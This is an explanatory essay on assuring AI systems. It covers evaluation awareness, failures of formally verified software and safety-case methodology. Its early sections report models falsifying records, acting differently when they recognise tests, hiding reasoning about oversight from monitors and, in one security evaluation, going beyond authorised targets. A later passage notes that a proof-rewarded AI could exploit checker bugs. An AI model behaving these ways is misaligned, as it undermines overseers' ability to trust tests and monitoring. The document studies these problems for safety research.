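In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether AI models could tell simulated tasks from real work. They took logs of their colleagues using Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in a simulated environment. They then showed AI models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

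The models identified the institute's actual safety tests more easily. In these tests, the model worked as a research assistant in an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Such tasks may look suspicious however realistic the simulation is. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the same tasks also arise in deployment, because the model would then be just as likely to take them for a test there.

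Near-chance accuracy at telling tests from real use is reassuring because behaviour can't depend on a difference that nothing in the input reveals. Suppose the refund agent overpays in 1 per cent of real conversations and in no tests. An observer shown an equal mix of the two could guess "real" whenever the agent overpays and "test" otherwise, and would be right about every test and 1 per cent of the real conversations, or 50.5 per cent overall. In general, if the best possible method of telling them apart has accuracy a on such a mix, the failure rate can't differ between tests and real use by more than 2a − 1. Santos-Grueiro proves a related limit using how much information the inputs carry about whether the system is being tested.

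By the same calculation, a model that can tell tests from use with only 50.5 per cent accuracy could still fail 1 per cent of the time in use after passing every test. It would take about 40,000 conversations to distinguish that accuracy from chance with reasonable confidence. A model that guesses badly when asked whether it is being tested may also respond to clues that its guesses don't reflect.

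### Measured rates of awareness

A simpler measure is how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. Across the institute's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it, compared with 12.7 and 17.1 per cent for the early Opus 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the sabotage tests from real work, even though it had mentioned tests less often.

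Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open models. They looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes real users' prompts from benchmark questions. In each model's best layer, this measure rated a random real prompt as closer to real use than a random benchmark question over 70 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Yet a language model acting as judge found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to benchmark questions. The internal measure hardly predicted which prompts would lead to a mention, with correlations below 0.19.

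Neither measure of awareness is reliable. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in style and subject, so the internal measure may partly detect those differences. The judge was told to choose the lower score when in doubt, and it can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express.

Training can also unintentionally increase a model's awareness of being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) traced this to a stage of training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model expressed such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tests.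 On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

The "metagaming" in the post's title is a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. OpenAI found such reasoning in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations between its staff and its programming agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These rates are far below those in alignment tests, but the samples come from different models and tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how well a model tells tests from real use.

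The difficulty remains in newer models. In the system card it released with Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic calls the model's rates of evaluation awareness significant and says that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports more metagaming in that model's written reasoning than in GPT-5.5's.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

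A model might notice a test without changing its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3's awareness of being tested affected how often it misbehaved, but later results are mixed. In one scenario, the model completes a survey whose answers could win it upgrades, then gives a safety board a copy that it may falsify. Over the training stage OpenAI studied, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. So testers can't assume that a model will behave better when it notices a test.

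Another comparison changed only the incentive. In one version, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a test would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below the threshold would. Reasoning about being tested increased greatly over training in the first version but not in the second. A single rate of test awareness for a model can therefore be misleading, because the rate depends on the incentives in the scenario.

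The most direct experiments use steering, which alters a model's internal activity while the task stays the same. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards the pattern of activity associated with tests, and the models generally mentioned being tested more often. The pattern therefore affects what the models write, but the researchers did not measure whether steering changed how safely the models behaved.

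The Longterm Wiki summarises an experiment that did measure behaviour. Steering reduced the share of answers that mentioned a test from about 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, and misbehaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. If these second-hand figures are right, the original test made the model look safer than it would be when unaware of being tested. But steering can also damage a model. One model that Heidari and colleagues studied returned empty answers at some settings. Researchers should therefore also steer the model equally strongly in an unrelated direction for comparison.

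### The dispute over alignment assessments

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to argue that alignment assessments can be weak evidence. A new model may do better on alignment tests because its behaviour has improved, or because it has become better at recognising the tests. If recognising a test makes the model behave better, part of the improvement may disappear in use. OpenAI cites Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as examples of models whose test results have already been influenced by this awareness. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

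Measuring how often models mention tests can't establish whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use, because a fall in this rate is ambiguous. In a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify records, metagaming (reasoning about tests or oversight) fell from 54.9 per cent late in training to 2.7 per cent at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations.

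OpenAI faced the same question over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI responded with a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

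Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI thus largely conceded the critics' point about what the tests can prove, but it still maintained that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

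The simulation is probably better evidence than the new test, since ordinary programming tasks give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitoring relied on that reasoning, flags could have dropped partly because misbehaviour was harder to see.

Developers can answer the critics more directly by comparing test results with records of real use. Williams and colleagues checked their ChatGPT forecasts this way, and the results are good evidence that some tests predict behaviour in use, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour they counted. Such a comparison can show that a model behaves worse after release only if someone notices the misbehaviour, and a model that conceals its reasoning from testers may also conceal it from monitors.

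## Records of verified and tested systems that failed

When a verified or well-tested system fails in use, at least one premise of the argument for its safety was false. Investigators can't tell which one from the failure alone, as Duhem argued, but they can often find out by reading the code, rerunning the system on the same inputs and examining the proof. The proof may contain an error, the specification may differ from what people wanted, or an assumption about the system's surroundings may be false.

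### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each system came with a machine-checked proof about how the copies stay consistent. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with duplicated messages, disk errors and other faults that occur in real networks and computers.

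| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code for communication | 5 | A server applied an old update again when the network duplicated a message |
| Unverified code for saving to disk | 3 | A server deleted its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | A server crashed when it received too many missed updates at once |
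| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

The first 11 bugs arose in the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs were valid, but their assumptions about this layer were false. The Chapar servers, for example, relied on the network to deliver each message exactly once, much as the refund proof relies on the payment service to pay each instruction only once.

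One of the 11 is harder to classify because it occurred in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function, part of Verdi, ran out of memory when a server had missed more than 500,000 requests. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use. Paulson writes that the evidence suggests bugs are not discovered in verified code, but here that is true only of the properties the developers had verified.

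One of the specification bugs led to a dispute about intent that no proof tool could settle. IronFleet carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew this, and that their idea of consistency didn't include carrying out each request exactly once.

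The bug in the build tool was more alarming because it could make the tool approve any program, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet's package combined incompatible 64-bit and 32-bit files, so the prover crashed, and the build tool stopped reading the output before it reached the crash message. The researchers recommend routinely giving a verifier programs it should reject. The refund agent's owners could do the same by running a deliberately faulty agent through their tests.

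Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols in more than eight months of looking. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The researchers warn against comparing these counts directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. But they give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified protocols. A verified component can violate a verified property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

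### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

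"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested, including the partly verified CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without warning. Six of these wrong-code bugs were in CompCert's unverified front end, which prepares a program for the verified stages. One of them made the compiler treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1.

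Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject numbers that were too large. It did, which prevented the bugs from producing a wrong program.

Testing found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, although it found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six processor-years of testing found no case in which the version under development in early 2011 generated wrong code. This is strong evidence because the same testers had found such errors in each commercial compiler within a few hours, which showed that their method could detect them. Evaluators of AI models rarely show this about their own methods.

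Csmith later found another kind of fault in CompCert. A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* describes cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error after its developers added a larger integer type. These cases don't contradict the theorem, which covers only programs that CompCert compiles successfully, but they still prevent users from compiling the affected programs.

The developers of the seL4 kernel publish a list of what could still go wrong. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof depends on assumptions including these:

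- about 340 lines of low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct;
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel;
- for the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could.

The developers say the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, but the model leaves out timing. The confidentiality proof therefore covers only the channels in the model.

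Klein (2009) reported that the original proof also assumed a correct compiler. The developers now verify the compiled program for some processors, which makes that assumption unnecessary there. They describe their list of assumptions as exhaustive, but admit that for virtual memory, readers have to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions. They think any of these assumptions is much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof.

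### Programs that AI wrote and proved correct

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but AI has begun to change this. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, provided that the original is smaller than a gigabyte, a limit set only to simplify the proof.

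A theorem can hold for a useless program, although De Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". This library's theorem would also hold for a compressor and a decompressor that both copied their input unchanged. It covers only data that the library itself compressed, not files from other sources. The library's developers had other proofs and tests, but these didn't cover everything either.

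In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes setting another Claude agent to attack the library. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. In about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that reads archive files trusted the size stated in a file and could try to reserve more memory than the computer had. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
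- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, could reserve far too little memory for an extremely large request and then write past the end of it. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

So the proofs were correct about what they covered, as with CompCert. But when researchers audit AI-written proofs more widely, they often find faults in the specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a manual inspection of a sample of successful results, in which about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals.

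A failed proof can reveal that a specification is wrong, but this is an unreliable check. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 81 specifications with known flaws. Systems built on Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi proved a program correct against 34, 33 and 24 of them, respectively. This happened more often when the flaw weakened the specification, since more programs satisfy a weaker specification. The Claude system proved programs correct against 13 of the 17 weakened specifications and 21 of the other 64. Comparing specifications exposed many more flaws than attempting proofs did. The GPT-5.4 system flagged 72 of the 81 by comparison and 41 while attempting proofs.

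The danger is greater if a model writes the specification after seeing a faulty program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when a verifier accepted an incorrect program, the model had more often copied the program's error into the specification than left something out. For example, if a refund program ignores earlier refunds, a model that reads it might write "each refund is at most the price", and the proof would succeed. Such cases were far less common than failed proofs, but the developer can at least see that a proof has failed.

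Partial specifications are also a problem in larger projects. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 real software issues, which they had to resolve with proofs. The usual failure was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour. Specifications were inadequate for 92 per cent of the unresolved issues, but also for 51 per cent of the resolved ones. A model can therefore repair a program correctly without proving what the user wanted to know.

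A verifier can accept a program without proving that it meets a specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines a system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples, but only 1.9 per cent had a proof tied to a stated specification. In the others, Dafny assumed the expected results and checked them only when the program ran, so its acceptance established little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Those programs may still be correct, because the 1.9 per cent figure measures how many samples had such a proof, not how many worked.

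### Errors in the proof checker

The checking itself worked in all these cases except IronFleet's build tool. Lean had worse problems in July 2026, when people found two faults in its kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof. According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use this fault to make the kernel accept any statement, even a false one. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the fault did not affect the procedure Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

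The second fault also got past that procedure. Ramana Kumar used the fault to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, he produced the "disproof" with AI assistance, and the team released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have this fault. But according to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both this fault and an unrelated one in nanoda that its developers had only recently fixed. Two independent checkers therefore protect well against accidental errors but less well against someone who studies both.

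Users can also weaken the guarantee by choosing to trust software outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function that returned one answer according to its logical definition and another when compiled. Combining the two answers gave a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel wasn't at fault, because the "proof" used an option that trusts the compiler. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen that it relied on the compiler.

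An honest mathematician is unlikely to find any of these faults by accident, but an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might search widely enough to find one. Its users should therefore treat its proofs as if they came from an attacker.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. An official inquiry traced the failure to navigation software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. The engineers had considered this risk and left the conversion unprotected because the number could not get that large on an Ariane 4 flight.

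Engineers had assumed that a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed would stay small enough for the navigation software to handle. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The value became too large during a calculation that Ariane 5 didn't need after lift-off, and both navigation units shut down because they ran the same software. The main computer then used an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles.

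A proof that assumed Ariane 4's limit on speed would not have revealed the fault in Ariane 5's navigation unit. Ariane 4's successful flights did not bound the risk either, because none had followed a trajectory like Ariane 5's. The inquiry found that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by testing the unit with Ariane 5's expected flight path, but had not done so.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

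A learned system can have a good overall record and still repeatedly fail in one kind of situation. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo after one of its cars drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 such violations that school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December.

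Waymo's crash record looks much better. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo was studying its own cars, so the result deserves some caution, but the school bus violations don't refute it. Illegally passing a school bus endangers children but rarely causes a crash, so crash counts barely reflect it. A low overall crash rate therefore doesn't establish that the cars behave safely around school buses.

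### Evaluations that were not isolated

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluators had wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated from the outside world.

Most assumptions behind an evaluation affect whether its result is correct, but the assumption that it is isolated affects whether it is safe to run. A failure of isolation may not show in the score, because a model can do equally well against a simulated target and a real one. Engineers therefore have to check isolation separately, before each run and after any change to the set-up.

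Proofs about agents also rely on conventional isolation for everything beneath the verified software. As an example of a failure at that level, Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel fault that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Sixteen bugs in three systems aren't enough to estimate how often verified software fails, because researchers would also need to know how many verified systems are in use and how long each has run. Although 11 of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, it doesn't follow that about two-thirds of future failures will start there. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and they acknowledge that they may have undercounted bugs elsewhere.

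People are also more likely to report a surprising failure than years of uneventful use. The programmer who tested the zlib library said the remarkable result was the absence of memory faults in the verified code, but put the bug in the title. Suppose 10 of 1,000 verified programs fail, and 100 of 1,000 unverified ones. If people publicise 90 per cent of the first group's failures and 9 per cent of the second's, there will be nine reports about each group. Someone who counted reports would conclude that verification made no difference, although it had cut failures by 90 per cent.

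Other failures never become public. Yang and colleagues say that no commercial compiler company welcomed their bug reports, partly because the findings could bring bad publicity. A customer who is refunded too much has little reason to complain. The shop's owners can estimate their own agent's failure rate by counting every refund and checking a random sample against the bank's payments, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

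## How a safety case joins proofs, tests and assumptions

The refund agent's owners have a proof about the gate, the program that caps refunds, and they can test the language model. The proof doesn't establish that the agent refunds the right people, and the tests can only put a bound on how often it fails under test conditions. A safety case is an argument, which other people can check, that uses both kinds of evidence to justify a decision about using the agent. Feakins and colleagues trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965.

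### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using the claims-argument-evidence notation. The main claim goes at the top, the narrower claims that support it go underneath, and evidence or assumptions go at the bottom. At each branch, the engineers explain in words why the claim above follows from what lies below, and this explanation is the argument.

Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby have developed a strict version of this method called Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow only five kinds of step:

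- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by stating what "safe enough" means.
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a design with the program built from it.
- **Calculation** works out a value for the whole system from values for its parts.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test report, a review or some other evidence.

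A step usually also has a side-claim stating the condition under which the lower claims establish the higher one, for example that a list of hazards is complete and includes combinations of hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby separate what evidence is from what it means. Their example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures were correct, but they didn't support armouring the fuselage, because they left out the planes that never came back. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that a plane could survive many hits to the fuselage but few to the engine, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Similarly, finding that an agent made no wrong decision in 3,000 practice conversations doesn't show, without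 further support, that it rarely makes wrong decisions with customers.

A safety case also uses mathematical proofs as evidence. It cites a proof to support the claim that the program meets its specification, and gives reasons to trust the proving tool. Accepting the tool's result is an inductive step, even though the proof itself is deductive, because the tools can fail. IronFleet's build tool, for example, reported success after the prover had crashed.

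### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the gate now adds up refunds for each payment, and the agent has made no wrong decision in 3,000 randomly chosen practice conversations. A wrong decision means refunding a customer who kept the goods or refusing one who deserves a refund. The owners' top claim is that the agent is safe enough to handle refunds in this shop until someone changes the model, its tools or the refund policy. They define "safe enough" to mean that no customer ever gets back more than they paid, and that the agent decides wrongly on fewer than 1 in 500 requests.

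| Claim | Support | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The gate meets its specification | A proof checker accepted the proof | Inductive |
| 2. No customer gets back more than they paid | Claim 1 and assumptions about payments and records | Deductive |
| 3. The agent decides wrongly in under 0.1% of practice conversations | 3,000 random practice conversations without a wrong decision | Inductive |
| 4. The agent decides wrongly on under 0.2% of real requests | Claim 3 and assumptions about customers and the model | Deductive |
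| 5. The agent is safe enough for this shop | Claims 2 and 4, and a side-claim about which harms matter | Deductive |

Claim 2 depends on the assumptions behind the gate's proof. These assumptions are about the running program, the route refunds take, the payment service and the shop's payment records.

Claim 4 assumes that no kind of request is more than twice as common among real customers as in the tests, and that the agent does equally well on each kind in both settings. If both assumptions hold, the agent's error rate in use is at most twice its error rate in the tests. Claim 5 relies on the side-claim that overpayments and wrong decisions are the only harms that matter to the owners.

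The step to claim 3 is inductive even if the tests are independent and the scoring is perfect, because an agent that fails 0.1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A claim about the reliability of the statistical method would follow deductively, but claim 4 depends on the agent's failure rate being within the limit.

Three of the five steps are deductive, but the top claim is still uncertain because the assumptions about customers are predictions and the records may contain mistakes. The layout shows that claim 2 doesn't depend on the tests, so the cap on refunds would still hold if the practice conversations were worthless.

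### Should every step be deductive?

Bloomfield and Rushby generally want each claim in a safety case to follow deductively from the claims and side-claim below it, which leaves doubt only in the evidence and the assumptions. Rushby had earlier argued that a step which only suggests its conclusion lacks a premise, and the two add that this gap may hide a safety flaw. They do allow exceptions. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the method, they ask for arguments that are "predominately deductive", and in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) they tell writers to flag any inductive step and take special care over it.

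This style is called "natural language deductivism". Unlike a mathematical proof, it starts from premises that are only reasonable or plausible, so its conclusion is too. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the name to a 1987 book by the philosopher Trudy Govier and say it began as a criticism, because informal arguments don't really work this way. They accept this about informal arguments in general, but think safety cases should meet a stricter standard than everyday debate.

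Everyday arguments often give reasons that support a conclusion but are not parts of a proof. For example, a shop manager might say that the agent is worth trying because three similar shops use it without trouble and its supplier has a good record. Adding the premise "if three similar shops use an agent without trouble and its supplier has a good record, it is worth trying" would make the argument valid, but this premise is no easier to check than the original argument. The premise that no kind of request is more than twice as common in use as in the tests is more useful, because the owners can compare the tests with their records of past requests.

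Kaas and Habli (2024) hold in *Assuring AI safety* that safety cases are informal arguments and can't make their conclusions certain. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who observed that practical arguments usually support their conclusions only tentatively, subject to exceptions, and that the standards for a good argument differ between fields. Their example is an AI system that predicts when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. A developer may only need to tell a colleague that the system scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, but a clinician would also need to know what the measure means and how it relates to patients' safety. The safety claim might not hold in another hospital or with untrained staff, so Kaas and Habli think it is an advantage that informal arguments can be revised.

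Kaas and Habli conclude that knowledge of a system's safety is always fallible. People can know that a system is safe if they reached that belief by a reliable process, even though they could have been wrong. They add that AI would rule out infallible knowledge even if a safety case aimed for it. Developers can't fully specify what they want an AI system to do or interpret its internal workings, and the same system may be used in many settings and affect whole populations.

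These reasons don't apply equally to every claim about an AI system. Nobody needs to interpret the language model to establish claim 2, because the gate limits refunds whatever the model does. Affecting more people makes a mistake more harmful but doesn't by itself make it more likely, although a system trained on patients in London may well do worse in Tokyo. Kaas and Habli's general conclusion still holds for claim 2, because the shop's records could be wrong.

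Bloomfield and Rushby ask for "indefeasible" justification, meaning that people have examined the doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. This is not certainty, since they also say that fallible humans can't know that the premises are true. The dispute over deductive guarantees is therefore mostly about whether to write possible exceptions into the premises or attach them to the conclusion as qualifications. Writing them as premises is probably better for safety, because reviewers can then test them one at a time. However, a case with many valid steps may look rigorous even when its premises are weak.

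Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging the strength of evidence by how much it changes people's confidence in a claim, because a claim can be probable for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In the earlier worked example, one passed test raised the probability that the agent is safe from 0.8 to 0.96, but most of that confidence existed before the test. A safe agent would pass with probability 0.961 and an unsafe one with probability 0.16, so a safe agent is about 6 times as likely to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend diverse evidence. After 3,000 clean conversations, the owners would expect another batch of the same kind to be clean, so they would learn more from a different check, such as having staff review a sample of real decisions.

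### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A real overpayment would rebut claim 2. A faulty scoring program would undermine the evidence for claim 3. A sudden change in what customers ask for would undercut the inference from claim 3 to claim 4.

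In Assurance 2.0, reviewers record each doubt as a "defeater" attached to the part of the argument tree that they doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that the affected claim and every claim above it then count as unsupported. If an investigation refutes the defeater, the claim regains its support, and the record stays in the case for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If the defeater proves correct, the developers must change the case or the system, unless the problem is small enough to accept.

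The duplicate order numbers were a defeater of this kind, and the owners changed the gate in response. Another reviewer might point out that the agent could lie to customers about the shop's returns policy. This defeater is correct, because neither the proof nor the tests cover such lies. It casts doubt on the side-claim about which harms matter, so the owners would have to find evidence about lying or limit their top claim to refunds.

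A correct defeater usually leaves a claim unsupported without making it false. For example, a purchase can have two records without any customer having been refunded twice.

Some engineers use eliminative argumentation, which builds the whole case out of defeaters. They start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein based the method on an idea of Francis Bacon's from 1620. The argument is deductive only if the list of defeaters includes every way the system could be unsafe. Duhem thought physicists could never establish that a list of rival theories was complete in this way.

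Goodenough and colleagues also proposed reporting confidence as a count, such as "9 out of 10 defeaters resolved". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the count isn't a probability, and that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. The count can also reward a superficial search. A team that lists ten trivial doubts and resolves them all scores higher than a team that finds 100 serious ones and resolves 95.

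Searching for defeaters is still valuable, because developers tend to look for evidence that their own system is safe. Barrett and colleagues compare developers to defence lawyers, who need a prosecutor to argue the other side. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said it helped that the reviewers were not trying to confirm the system's safety.

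Nobody can resolve every doubt, so Bloomfield and Rushby let developers accept one if its likelihood, combined with its worst consequences, stays below a set threshold. Small doubts can add up, so ten of one kind may be acceptable when 100 are not. The refund agent's owners may be unable to rule out that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. If it does, an assumption behind claim 4 is false. But the gate limits how much they could lose in refunds, which may make the doubt acceptable.

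### How confident each part must be

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an AI model can't help people carry out cyberattacks. They worked on the part about new kinds of attack and focused on the claim that the developer could detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. Each of these rests on evidence and a side-claim. A further side-claim is that the three stages follow one another without delay, which makes seven components in all.

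If the seven are independent and must all be true, the probability that they are is the product of their probabilities. With 99.3 per cent confidence in each, this is

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952.

The alternative is to add up the doubts. Each component has a 0.7 per cent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 per cent, and confidence in the conclusion is at least

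1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951.

Confidence of 95 per cent in the conclusion requires about 99.3 per cent in each component. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95 per cent in each.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They had a panel of language models estimate the probability that various objections to the template would prove correct. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. The estimates varied little over ten runs, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour, but models that share a mistake would also agree. The panel had been better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of questions, which is some evidence that it is useful.

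Multiplying the probabilities for a safety case's components is unreliable when the components share causes of error. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revising the safety case and taking the model offline, so these components aren't independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that doubts can be added up even when claims are correlated, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that adding doubts also requires independence.

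If each of seven components has a 99.3 per cent probability of being true, the probability that all seven are true lies between 95.1 per cent, if no two can be false together, and 99.3 per cent, if they can only all be false at once. A shared cause of error can therefore raise confidence in a conclusion that requires all seven, as long as the individual probabilities already account for that cause.

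The components of a safety case often don't fail independently. Suppose a case has seven components, each 99.3 per cent likely to hold under normal funding, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a budget cut that lowers each figure to 50 per cent. If the components are independent at each funding level, the probability that all seven hold is 0.98 × 0.993⁷ + 0.02 × 0.5⁷, or about 93.3 per cent. Each component alone has a 98.3 per cent overall chance of holding, and multiplying seven of these figures as if they were independent would give 88.8 per cent, which is too low.

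Shared causes of error do more damage when two pieces of evidence are meant to back each other up. Suppose the proof about the gate has a 1 per cent chance of being misleading and a separate set of tests on the gate has a 5 per cent chance. If the two failures are independent, both mislead only 0.05 per cent of the time. But if the same engineer wrote the faulty rule "no single refund exceeds the price" into both the specification and the scoring program, both could mislead together up to 1 per cent of the time, 20 times as often.

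Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, partly because both penalise thoroughness. An eighth component at 99.3 per cent would lower the product from 95.2 to 94.5 per cent, even if the developers had added it to make a hidden assumption explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method distinguishes claims that cover different circumstances from claims that support the same conclusion in different ways. Claims of the second kind can increase confidence.

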